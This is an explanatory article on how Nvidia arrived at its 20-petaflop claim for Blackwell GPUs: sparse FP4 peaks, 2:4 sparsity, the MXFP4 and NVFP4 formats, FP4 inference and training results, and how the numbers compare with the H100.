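# Nvidia Blackwell's 4-bit precision and the 20-petaflop claim of 2024

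## What did Nvidia announce, and where does the figure of 20 petaflops come from?

Blackwell is a line of graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use in data centres to train and run AI models. Its designer, the American company Nvidia, announced it on 18 March 2024 and quoted a speed of up to 20 petaflops per GPU. A petaflop here means 10^15 (a million billion) arithmetic operations per second. The 20-petaflop figure is a theoretical peak for the fastest version of the chip when it multiplies matrices of four-bit numbers and half the entries in one of the two matrices are zero. With ordinary matrices, the same chip's peak is 10 petaflops.

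### Floating-point operations and Tensor Cores

A floating-point number is the binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a few bits (the exponent) give the rough size, and the remaining bits (the mantissa) give the digits. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The number in FP16, FP8 and FP4 is how many bits each value uses. BF16 is another 16-bit format, which uses more bits for the exponent than FP16 does.

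Nearly all the arithmetic in a large language model is matrix multiplication. Each layer holds tables of learned numbers, called weights, and multiplies them by a table of values from the previous layer, called activations. To compute each entry in the result, the model multiplies the numbers in a row of one table by the matching numbers in a column of the other, then adds up the products. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, half multiplications and half additions.

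Nvidia's GPUs do this work on Tensor Cores, which Nvidia (2022), in its technical introduction to the previous-generation H100, described as specialised cores for multiplying matrices and accumulating the results. Their peak figures come from a short calculation, which Lockwood works through for the H100 in *peak FLOPS*. Each Tensor Core performs 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle on BF16 numbers, which count as 1,024 operations. The GPU has 528 Tensor Cores and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 989 trillion operations per second, or 0.99 petaflops. This calculation requires no test run; it gives the rate the chip would reach if every Tensor Core were multiplying on every cycle. According to Lockwood, the H100's general-purpose circuits peak at about 0.13 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic.

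Shorter numbers raise the peak rate because the same hardware can process more of them at once. Two 8-bit values take the space of one 16-bit value in memory and on the wires, and circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit in the same area. On the H100, FP8 takes half the storage of FP16 and runs at twice the rate. Blackwell adds FP4, which doubles the rate again. Nvidia builds its GPUs from repeating blocks called streaming multiprocessors. According to *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, the Hot Chips conference slides by Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024), each of these blocks can perform 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per cycle in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4.

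Nvidia chose to build in the doubling, which does not follow automatically from the bit count. Blackwell also accepts 6-bit numbers, but these run no faster than 8-bit ones. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024), published on the hardware site AnandTech on launch day, explained that the Tensor Cores essentially process them as FP8.

### The announcement of 18 March 2024

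Nvidia presented Blackwell at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. In the press release, Nvidia (2024) described a GPU with 208 billion transistors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it as two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, each about as large as TSMC's process can print. A link carrying 10 terabytes per second joins the dies, so they appear to software as one GPU. Blackwell's "per GPU" figures therefore cover two dies, whereas the H100 has only one.

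In the release, Nvidia also promised "new 4-bit floating point AI inference capabilities" (inference means running a trained model). It gave a speed only for a whole rack, the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. Nvidia credited the rack with "1.4 exaflops of AI performance", or 1,400 petaflops, but did not specify the number format or mention sparsity, the assumption that some of the values are zero. The release does not include the 20-petaflop figure.

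The 20-petaflop figure came from Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, who briefed reporters on the launch. According to CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs, Promised To 'Unlock Breakthroughs' In GenAI*, Buck said Blackwell could reach up to 20 petaflops in the new FP4 format, against 4 petaflops for an H100 in FP8. CRN's account doesn't mention sparsity, which is also hard to find in the specifications that circulated at the time. On the day of the launch, the server maker AMAX (2024) published a table for the GB200 that listed a single FP4 figure of 1,440 petaflops for the rack and 40 petaflops for each "superchip" of two GPUs and a CPU, with no separate figures for ordinary (dense) matrices.

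### From the rack to the single GPU

Dividing the rack's 1,440 petaflops by its 72 GPUs gives 20 per GPU, as does dividing the superchip's 40 by its two GPUs. Nvidia (2026) added the missing condition in a footnote to its later Blackwell datasheet: the Tensor Core figures are "in sparse", and the dense figures are half as large. A dense figure counts only multiplications that the chip actually performs. One GPU in a GB200 therefore peaks at 10 petaflops of dense FP4. Nvidia also gave 10 petaflops for the original Blackwell in a technical article about a faster variant, where the sparse figure would not have been comparable with the variant's dense one.

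Peak speed also depends on the version of the Blackwell GPU. Smith pointed out at the launch that only the GB200 reaches 20 petaflops, and that the B200, the version for ordinary servers, is about 10% slower. Nvidia sells the B200 on a board of eight, the HGX B200, rated at 144 petaflops sparse and 72 dense, or 18 and 9 per GPU. Electrical power accounts for at least part of the gap, since a GPU in the GB200 may draw up to 1,200 watts and a B200 up to 1,000. A third version, the B100, fits the 700-watt slots of existing H100 servers, and its eight-GPU board was to reach 112 petaflops, or 14 per GPU. The name "B200" is ambiguous, because Nvidia's press release described the GB200 as two "B200 Tensor Core GPUs" joined to a Grace CPU. It can therefore refer to a chip with a peak of 20 petaflops or to one with a peak of 18.

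The table gives the peak rates per GPU. The Blackwell figures come from Nvidia's datasheet. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's product page, which gives the sparse rates, and from Lockwood's list, which gives both sparse and dense rates.

| Peak per GPU, in petaflops | H100 | B200 | One GPU in a GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 or BF16, dense | 0.99 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| FP16 or BF16, sparse | 1.98 | 4.5 | 5 |
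| FP8, dense | 1.98 | 4.5 | 5 |
| FP8, sparse | 3.96 | 9 | 10 |
| FP4, dense | no FP4 support | 9 | 10 |
| FP4, sparse | no FP4 support | 18 | 20 |
| Maximum power, in watts | 700 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Buck's 4 petaflops for the H100 are the 3.96 in the table, rounded up, so both sides of that comparison included sparsity.

Halving the bits and assuming sparsity each double the peak, so every number in the table except the smallest and largest for each chip appears twice. A bare figure in petaflops is therefore ambiguous, and grouping GPUs in pairs adds to the ambiguity. "20 petaflops" is the sparse FP4 peak of one GPU in a GB200, but it is also the dense FP4 peak and the sparse FP8 peak of the two GPUs together. Smith's article correctly lists "20 PFLOPS" of dense FP4 in the GB200 column of a table, but that column covers the whole superchip, with both GPUs. Reading it as a per-GPU figure overstates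 the GPU's dense peak by a factor of two.

### How 2:4 sparsity doubles the figure

The zeros have to follow a pattern called 2:4 structured sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring values must be zero. Suppose that four neighbouring weights in a trained model are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.4. The model's developer keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.9 and −0.4, and sets the others to zero. Software then packs the two remaining weights together and adds a small label recording that they came from the first and fourth places. To multiply this group by four activations *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the Tensor Core uses the label to pick out *a* and *d* and computes 0.9*a* − 0.4*d*, which takes two multiplications instead of four.

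This is fast because the zeros follow a regular pattern. If they were scattered at random, some groups would need four multiplications and others none, and parts of the circuit would have to wait for the rest. With exactly two values kept in every group, the work divides evenly and the Tensor Core processes the matrix in half the time, as Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) describe in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*.

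Nvidia's sparse figures count the skipped operations as though the chip had carried them out. Lockwood says the GPU "doesn't actually do twice as much math". Multiplying the two 4,096-row matrices from the earlier example takes 137 billion operations, which a GPU in a GB200 would finish in about 14 microseconds at its dense FP4 peak. With a 2:4 pattern in one of the matrices, it would perform about 69 billion operations in about 7 microseconds, but the sparse figure would count all 137 billion. The arithmetic circuits would work at 10 petaflops in both cases.

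There is a case for counting this way, because a model with zeros in the right places produces its answer in half the time, and the user has no reason to care how many multiplications that took. But trained weights do not come with two zeros in every four. Setting half of them to zero changes what the model computes, so the developer normally has to train it further to recover accuracy.

Few seem to have thought this worth doing. Ibarra and colleagues, writing for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, note that Nvidia has offered 2:4 sparsity for weights since Ampere, the generation before the H100, but that "nobody used it, because it meant pruning the model and retraining". Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) had made the same complaint for the firm sixteen months earlier, in March 2025, in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*. They wrote that Nvidia quotes its headline figures with a sparsity "which no one uses"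 and that the dense rate is the one that matters in practice.

"Nobody" is probably too strong, and neither article counts deployed models, but Nvidia's own practice supports the general point. Its page for HGX boards compares the B200's estimated performance on a real language model with that of its successor, Rubin, which can apply the pattern to activations while the model runs and so needs no retraining. The note under that comparison gives the B200's setting as "Dense NVFP4", NVFP4 being Nvidia's own 4-bit format. The B200 estimate therefore leaves out the feature that accounts for half of the chip's headline number.

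### How the qualifiers fell away

Several reports of the launch left out the FP4 format, sparsity, or both. Data Center Knowledge (2024), also citing Buck's briefing, wrote of "20 petaflop of AI performance on a single GPU" without giving a format. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* also gives the GPU 20 petaflops without a format, and mentions FP4 only for the eight-GPU board's 144 petaflops. Eight GPUs at 20 petaflops each would total 160. The 16-petaflop gap comes from the difference between the B200 and the GPUs in the GB200, which the article does not explain. The Decoder gave 10 petaflops in FP8 and 20 in FP4, but also left out sparsity.

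*Blackwell Unveiled*, by the analysis firm TechInsights, gets the format wrong. It gives the chip "20 PFLOPS of FP8 compute power", which is twice the sparse FP8 peak of the fastest Blackwell GPU and four times the dense one. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with the superchip, whose two GPUs together reach 20 petaflops in sparse FP8. The launch specifications listed that number right below the 40 petaflops for FP4. Similar mistakes continued well after the launch. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives the B200 10 petaflops in FP4 but 4.5 in FP8, combining the dense FP4 rate of the GB200 version with the dense FP8 rate of the slower version.

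Nvidia did little to prevent the confusion in its own documents. In its datasheet for the DGX B200, a complete server with eight of the GPUs, Nvidia (2024) gave the performance as "72 petaFLOPS training and 144 petaFLOPS inference" without stating the number formats. The 144 can only be sparse FP4, but the 72 could be either dense FP4 or sparse FP8. Nvidia's *GTC Wrap-Up*, a summary of the keynote, paired training with FP8 and inference with FP4, so the 72 is a sparse FP8 figure.

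Nvidia now lists both sparse and dense figures for FP4. Its current page for the DGX B200 gives 144 and 72 petaflops, and its GB200 page gives 1,440 and 720 for the rack and 40 and 20 for the superchip. For the other formats, the GB200 page gives only the sparse figure. The rack's FP8 entry is therefore 720 petaflops, the same as its dense FP4 entry, although its dense FP8 peak is 360. A reader who compares the two entries could wrongly conclude that going from eight bits to four gains nothing.

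## How can four bits per number be enough?

Four bits allow only sixteen codes, so an FP4 number on its own is very coarse. A trained model can usually still run on FP4 inputs with little loss of accuracy, because each small group of numbers shares a more precise multiplier and the chip adds up the products in 32-bit arithmetic. Training a model in FP4 is harder, and developers still do part of the work in formats with more bits.

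### What four bits can represent

Blackwell's FP4 numbers use a layout called E2M1, with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. The exponent selects a range, and the mantissa bit selects one of two values in it. Exponent 00 gives 0 or 0.5, 01 gives 1 or 1.5, 10 gives 2 or 3, and 11 gives 4 or 6. The sign bit makes the value positive or negative.

Most weights in a language model are much smaller than 1, and anything below 0.25 would round to zero. Software therefore divides the numbers by a scale that spreads them over the range from −6 to 6, and the hardware multiplies by the scale afterwards. A single scale for a whole matrix works badly. Suppose the largest value is 60 and all the others lie between −2 and 2. Dividing by 10 makes the 60 fit but shrinks everything else to 0.2 or less, which rounds to zero. If each short block of neighbouring values has its own scale, the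 60 affects the rounding only in its own block.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 values, each with an 8-bit scale. The scale has an exponent and no mantissa, so it must be a power of two, such as 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Sharing eight bits among 32 values adds a quarter of a bit to each, for a total of 4.25 bits per value. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes hardware standards, included MXFP4 in a 2023 specification, before Nvidia announced Blackwell.

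NVFP4 halves the block to 16 values and stores the scale as an 8-bit floating-point number in the E4M3 format, which has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. Between 1 and 2, for example, the scale can also be 1.125, 1.25 and so on in steps of an eighth. Including the scale, storage averages 4.5 bits per value.

E4M3 scales cover a much narrower range than powers of two, from about 0.002 to 448, so NVFP4 adds one 32-bit scale for the whole tensor (the complete table of weights or activations). Suppose the largest value in a tensor is 0.1, but the largest in one of its blocks is 0.001. That block's scale would be 0.001 ÷ 6, or about 0.00017, which E4M3 would round to zero. Multiplying every block scale in the tensor by 26,880 raises this one to about 4.5 and the largest scale to 448. The tensor scale undoes the multiplication at the end.

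NVFP4 is harder to date than MXFP4. In a March 2024 press release, Nvidia promised 4-bit floating point without naming a format, but it now says NVFP4 arrived with the Blackwell architecture. Nvidia explained the format publicly in a June 2025 blog post, *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, though the name may have appeared in software documentation before then. It is safest to date the hardware to 2024 and the published description to June 2025 at the latest.

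### One block in both formats

Suppose the largest value in a block is 7.2, the block also contains 3.0 and 0.4, and the tensor scale is 1. Bringing 7.2 down to 6 would take a scale of 1.2. The nearest E4M3 value is 1.25, while MXFP4 has to choose between 1 and 2. With a scale of 1, the 7.2 would overflow and become 6. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers say they typically round the scale up because such overflows have disrupted training in the 8-bit version of the format. Rounding up here gives MXFP4 a scale of 2.

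| Original value | NVFP4 code | NVFP4 result (code × 1.25) | MXFP4 code | MXFP4 result (code × 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 6 | 7.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.0 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |

NVFP4 comes closer on the largest and smallest values. MXFP4 happens to reproduce the 3.0 exactly, while NVFP4 misses it by 0.5. NVFP4's total squared error over the three values is about half of MXFP4's (0.39 against 0.80).

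MXFP4 also wastes part of its short list here, because no value in the block is large enough to need code 6, which would stand for 12. The worst case is a block whose largest value is just over 3. Its scale rounds up to 1, so codes 4 and 6 both go unused.

NVFP4 has its own weakness, the wide gap between 4 and 6. When the largest value in a block maps to 6, the format can't represent anything between two-thirds of that maximum and the maximum. *Four Over Six* (2025) proposes a remedy that needs no new hardware. For each block, software tries mapping the largest value to both 4 and 6, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error. For the block in the table, mapping to 4 gives 7, 2.625 and 0. The overall error is slightly smaller, even though this rounds 0.4 to 0.

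### How well do models run in FP4?

Multiplying two matrices involves long sums, in which many of the rounding errors cancel. The Tensor Core multiplies the 4-bit codes, applies the two block scales to each partial sum, and accumulates the total in FP32. Individual values can therefore have large errors while the final result changes little.

Developers usually make an FP4 model by converting a finished one. Nvidia did this with DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compared it with the original FP8 version on seven evaluations. Accuracy fell by 1% or less on key language tasks. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the FP4 version scored 2% higher. Rounding a model's numbers doesn't make it better at mathematics, so that gain is presumably noise, and the small losses may be partly noise too.

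*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a newer Nvidia paper about two of its own open models, covers harder tasks and lists BF16 and NVFP4 results for one of the models on thirteen measures. The NVFP4 version did worse on seven, better on four and the same on two, with an average loss of about 0.15 percentage points. It matched BF16 at 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and fell from 76.5% to 75.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out long tasks at a command line. The score there fell from 24.4% to 22.1%, a loss of about a tenth. The average doesn't show this drop, which would matter to someone who mainly uses the model for such work.

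Both comparisons come from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Other companies' evidence is less direct. Red Hat (2026) has converted open models with between 8 billion and more than 400 billion parameters to NVFP4, and reports that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model takes about 3.3 times less storage in that format than in BF16. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models use MXFP4 weights. DeepSeek's V4 does too, but only for its "experts", the many sub-networks of which the model uses a few at a time. Both companies are commercial developers, and their use of 4-bit weights in their own models suggests that they found the loss acceptable, but doesn't show how large it is.

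According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek introduced the rounding during post-training, the stage after the main training run, instead of only converting a finished model. At each step, software rounded the expert weights to FP4 before using them, then applied the corrections to a full 32-bit copy. This let the model adapt to the rounding errors it would meet in use. The multiplications with those weights ran in FP8 during this training.

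Four-bit weights save memory at any activation precision, but the peak FP4 rate applies only when the activations are 4-bit too. When Nvidia compared GPT-OSS-120B with one of its own models, it ran GPT-OSS-120B's MXFP4 weights with 8-bit activations. A model can therefore be called "4-bit" without using the arithmetic behind the 20-petaflop figure.

NVFP4 still loses some accuracy, part of which researchers have been able to recover. *MixFP4*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a second 4-bit layout with more evenly spaced values and lets each block use whichever layout suits it better. This improved accuracy over plain NVFP4 across several model families, but it would require slightly larger Tensor Cores.

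### Nvidia's 2025 training study

Training is harder to do with low-precision numbers than inference is. The forward pass produces a prediction, and the backward pass computes gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the prediction error. A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights, needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Gradients are often tiny, and if rounding always shifts them in the same direction, the rounding errors add up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

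Early attempts at FP4 training were small. In *Towards Efficient Pre-training*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters, simulating FP4 in software. They trained one with 774 million parameters on about 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They kept attention and the weight gradients in FP8 and ran the last 5–10% of training in FP16. The results nearly matched FP16, but much of the work still used longer formats. In August 2025, Nvidia's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* described FP4 training as still in the research phase.

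*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a far larger experiment, in which Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher with NVFP4 for most of the run. The gap grew to just over 1.5% near the end, as Nvidia reduced the size of the training steps.

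Scores on other tests were mixed. NVFP4 was ahead on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K (92.3% against 89.1%) and behind on the harder MATH (81.5% against 83.3%). It was weakest on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%. Nvidia suspects noise, because the score on one of the two coding tests dropped at the very last checkpoint. The other test was lower too, so that drop explains only part of the gap, but noise could still account for all of it. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) later trained two smaller-scale setups three times each with an unchanged recipe, and coding scores varied by around 6% between runs, compared with Nvidia's gap of about 5%.

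The study has two limits. Nvidia tested the finished models in BF16, so the scores reflect the effect of 4-bit training but not any further loss from running the models in FP4. The training run also simulated FP4 by rounding numbers and then multiplying them in BF16, as Nvidia acknowledged in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), so it could measure accuracy but not speed.

### Four techniques that keep training stable

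Nvidia needed four techniques to get this result, and removing any of them made the loss worse.

The most important step was to keep some layers out of FP4. Training failed when every linear layer used FP4, and the last layers were the most sensitive. Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. The core attention calculations, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the output layer and the normalization steps also stayed in BF16 or FP32. The master copy of the weights, their gradients and the optimizer state (the running averages that set the size of each update) stayed in FP32 because they have to accumulate small changes.

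A second technique, the random Hadamard transform, deals with outliers. It replaces 16 neighbouring values with 16 mixtures, each of which adds and subtracts all the originals in a different pattern. A group with one value of 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4, which FP4 handles easily. If the same transform is applied to both matrices, it cancels out in their product, apart from rounding error. Nvidia used it only for the multiplication that produces the weight gradients, because it did not help elsewhere.

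The forward pass reads weights along rows, and the backward pass reads them along columns. With ordinary blocks of 16, the same weight could round to different values in the two passes, and the gradients would be for a slightly different model. Nvidia gave each 16-by-16 square of weights a single scale, so both passes use the same rounded values.

Stochastic rounding removes rounding bias from gradients. Ordinary rounding turns 2.4 into 2 every time, while stochastic rounding turns it into 3 40% of the time and into 2 the other 60%, so the average over many steps is still 2.4. This adds more error to each value, and when Nvidia tried it on weights or activations in a smaller model, training diverged.

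The remaining gap in loss can also be avoided by giving up 4-bit precision for part of the training. When Nvidia switched the 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, its loss matched the FP8 version's. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and put just 6% of the total computation into BF16.

### Better recipes, and the case of MXFP4

In October 2026, Agrusa and colleagues, from Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, compared training recipes on up to a trillion tokens and combined the best parts into a recipe called Mosaic. It returns to one-dimensional blocks for weights, uses the adaptive scales of *Four Over Six*, and replaces stochastic rounding with a method that removes the bias while adding less error. Mosaic's final loss was within 1.2% of BF16's for an 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% for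 a 30-billion-parameter one. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe.

Those improvements were well beyond the variation between repeated runs, but they barely changed test scores. Only two of twelve comparisons with the older recipe differed by more than the noise, both in Mosaic's favour. The better recipe also still needed higher precision in some layers, since the 8-billion-parameter run diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in NVFP4.

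MXFP4 did worse than NVFP4 in Nvidia's tests. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens ended with a loss about 2.5% above BF16 in MXFP4, against 1.5% in NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. Nvidia has an interest in that result, and its rival AMD has published one more favourable to MXFP4. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model from scratch to a loss of 3.335, 0.2% above BF16. The team used three of Nvidia's techniques and added a fix for weights that sit near a rounding boundary and keep flipping between two codes. The fix moves such a weight to the code it currently rounds to.

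But AMD's run covered only about 2 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. The AMD result is encouraging for MXFP4, but it isn't enough to outweigh a comparison over a trillion tokens.

### Which models have developers trained in FP4?

Nvidia has trained two large models with NVFP4 and released their weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion. Unlike the 2025 study, this work used real FP4 multiplications. In both models, Nvidia kept the attention layers and the last 15% of the network in higher precision.

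Instead of training a second Ultra in BF16 for comparison, Nvidia took copies of the model at three points in training, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and found an average difference in loss of less than 0.4%. This check is useful but imperfect because FP4 training had already shaped the weights each copy started from. By the end of Super's training, 7% of its weights had gradients of exactly zero. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, probably because it rounds the smallest values to zero.

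Developers outside the Nemotron project have made different choices. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion of its 6 trillion tokens and in BF16 for the rest. Its developers did not keep the first or last layers in higher precision, which suggests that whether those layers need protection depends on the model's design or on the rest of the recipe.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, was more cautious with its Inkling 2 Small. According to the company's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, published in November 2026, the model's expert layers used NVFP4 throughout training, but only in the forward pass. The backward pass, where biased rounding does the most harm, ran in an 8-bit format. The forward pass accounts for about a third of a layer's multiplication work, so at most a third of the arithmetic in the model's training steps could run at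 the FP4 rate.

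## Can the figure fairly be compared with earlier GPUs' FP8 and FP16 figures?

The 20-petaflop figure can fairly be compared with the H100's sparse FP8 peak of about 4 petaflops as a measure of each chip's speed in its fastest format. The gain is 5 times, with a factor of 2 from shorter numbers and a factor of 2.5 from the hardware. The gain over the H100's dense FP16 peak of 0.99 petaflops is about 20 times, mostly because the number format changes and the Blackwell figure counts multiplications skipped through sparsity.

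### The factors in each comparison

The H100's published peaks offer four baselines for the same 20 petaflops.

| H100 baseline | Petaflops | Total ratio | From sparsity | From the format | From the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, sparse | 3.96 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| FP8, dense | 1.98 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| FP16, sparse | 1.98 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| FP16, dense | 0.99 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

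The arithmetic is right in every row, but only the last column shows how the peak changes when a developer moves a model from one chip to the other without changing anything else. Smith made this distinction on launch day, giving 2.5 times the H100's rate at equal precision and 5 times for models that can use FP4.

### What the 2.5 times consists of

A Blackwell GPU uses twice as much silicon as the H100 and up to 1.7 times the power, so its speed gain per unit of silicon or per watt is much smaller than its total gain. The table shows these adjusted gains for the three Blackwell versions, based on dense FP16 peaks and maximum power ratings.

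| Gain over the H100 at equal precision | B100 | B200 | One GPU in a GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per GPU | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.53 |
| Per die | 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Per watt | 1.77 | 1.59 | 1.47 |
| Per transistor | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

A few weeks after the launch, Patel and Nishball (2024) made the same calculation in SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*. They put the B200's FP16 gain per unit of silicon area at 14%, which they called "hardly what one would expect from a brand-new architecture", and the GB200's gain per watt at 47%. The fastest version gains least per watt because higher clock speeds require disproportionately more power.

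The transistor row is a little unfair to Blackwell, which uses some of its transistors for things that don't show up in an FP16 rate, such as FP4 circuits and a larger on-chip L2 cache. The cache grew from 50 to 126 megabytes, according to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*.

Each Blackwell die gains only 14% over the H100, although each of its streaming multiprocessors does twice as much per cycle in both FP16 and FP8, according to the table that Tirumala and Wong showed at Hot Chips in 2024. The gain is smaller per die because each Blackwell die has far fewer multiprocessors. The H100 has 528 Tensor Cores on one die, with four in each multiprocessor, so it has 132 multiprocessors. Chips and Cheese report that a B200 die has 80, of which Nvidia enables 74. Twice the work from 56% as many multiprocessors gives 1.12 times the throughput, and a slightly higher clock speed raises that to 1.14.

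Nvidia had little choice about this, because the two chips are made with closely related versions of the same TSMC process, and a block that does twice as much takes up more room. Tirumala and Wong also mention a higher number of blocks on their slide. The whole GPU does have more (148 against 132), but only because it has a second die.

In March 2024, Smith left open whether the GB200's extra speed came from a higher clock or more working cores. The same arithmetic shows that it came from both, but mostly from the clock. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) lists 152 visible blocks on a GB200 GPU and a maximum clock of 2,062 MHz. With 152 blocks, the GB200 needs a clock of about 2,010 MHz to reach its rated 2.5 petaflops in FP16, while the B200, with 148 blocks, needs about 1,860 MHz to reach its 2.25 petaflops.

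For a buyer, peak arithmetic per dollar is a more useful comparison than peak arithmetic per die, since customers rent the B200's two dies as one GPU. SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100* uses a cost model that estimates a B200 at $2.07 an hour and an H100 at $1.55. At those rates, a dollar buys 1.7 times as much peak FP8 arithmetic on the B200 as on the H100, or 3.4 times as much if the B200 can run the job in FP4.

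### The case for counting FP4

Nvidia can reasonably object that separating the format from the hardware understates what its engineers built. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, and no software update could give it the factor of 2. It can store a 4-bit model, but software has to convert the numbers to a longer format before multiplying them, so the arithmetic runs no faster than FP8. Patel and Nishball therefore use the H100's FP8 rate when they compare the chips in FP4.

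The circuits also work as specified. In *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, Chen and Patel (2026) timed individual Tensor Core instructions on B200s and came close to the theoretical peak in every format, with almost no penalty for the block scales. That test kept hundreds of instructions queued. Real programs typically queue between one and four, and the rate reached at most 78–80% of peak with four. But the loss was similar across formats, so FP4 kept its advantage over FP8.

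The case for comparing the figures also assumes that a four-bit multiplication does the same job as an eight-bit one, as long as the model's answers stay as good. For many language models they nearly do. Other work needs more multiplications in FP4 than in FP8 to get the same result. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) reconstructs 64-bit matrix products, of the kind that scientific simulations use, from many low-precision ones. Its best FP8 method needs 30 multiplications of whole matrices, and its best FP4 method needs 59. On a B200, where FP4 runs at twice the FP8 rate, the two would take almost the same time at peak, so the extra FP4 petaflops would bring almost no speedup. Native 64-bit arithmetic is slower on the B200 than on the H100. Smith's launch-day table lists 40 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) for the B200's Tensor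 Cores and 67 for the H100's.

So the factor of 2 is a real gain for neural networks that tolerate FP4, but how much of it users get depends on how much of their work can move to FP4.

### Why a doubled rate does not double a model's speed

Suppose a model takes 100 seconds to process some text in FP8, and 80 of those seconds go to multiplications that FP4 can do twice as fast. Those 80 seconds become 40, so the total falls to 60 and the job runs 1.67 times faster. If only half the original time went to such multiplications, the job would run 1.33 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, the work that doesn't speed up limits the gain, so even infinitely fast FP4 circuits would make the first job only 5 times faster.

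Faster matrix multiplication does not speed up every part of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention consists of two matrix multiplications with a set of exponentials in between, which separate circuits calculate. According to *Attn-QAT* (2026), the B200 has roughly twice the H100's matrix throughput but the same exponential rate. Running both multiplications in FP4 therefore brought no speedup on a B200, although running only the first in FP4 did. On the B300, a later Blackwell GPU with twice the exponential rate, attention in a mixture of FP4 and FP8 ran up to 1.74 times as fast as in BF16.

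A higher FP4 peak doesn't necessarily make a program faster. The B300's dense FP4 peak is about 1.5 times the GB200's, yet on one test with long inputs, the attention program in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* reached 2.95 petaflops on the B300 and 3.00 on the GB200. The GB200 result is 30% of its dense FP4 peak and 15% of the advertised 20 petaflops.

Whole models fall between these extremes. A Blackwell GPU's peak FP4 throughput is 4 times its 16-bit peak. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov et al., 2025) reports speedups on a B200 of up to 3.6 times for single layers, close to that limit, but only 2.2 times end to end. If the layers that moved to FP4 all ran 3.6 times faster, they must have taken up about three-quarters of the original running time, not far from the 80% in the example above.

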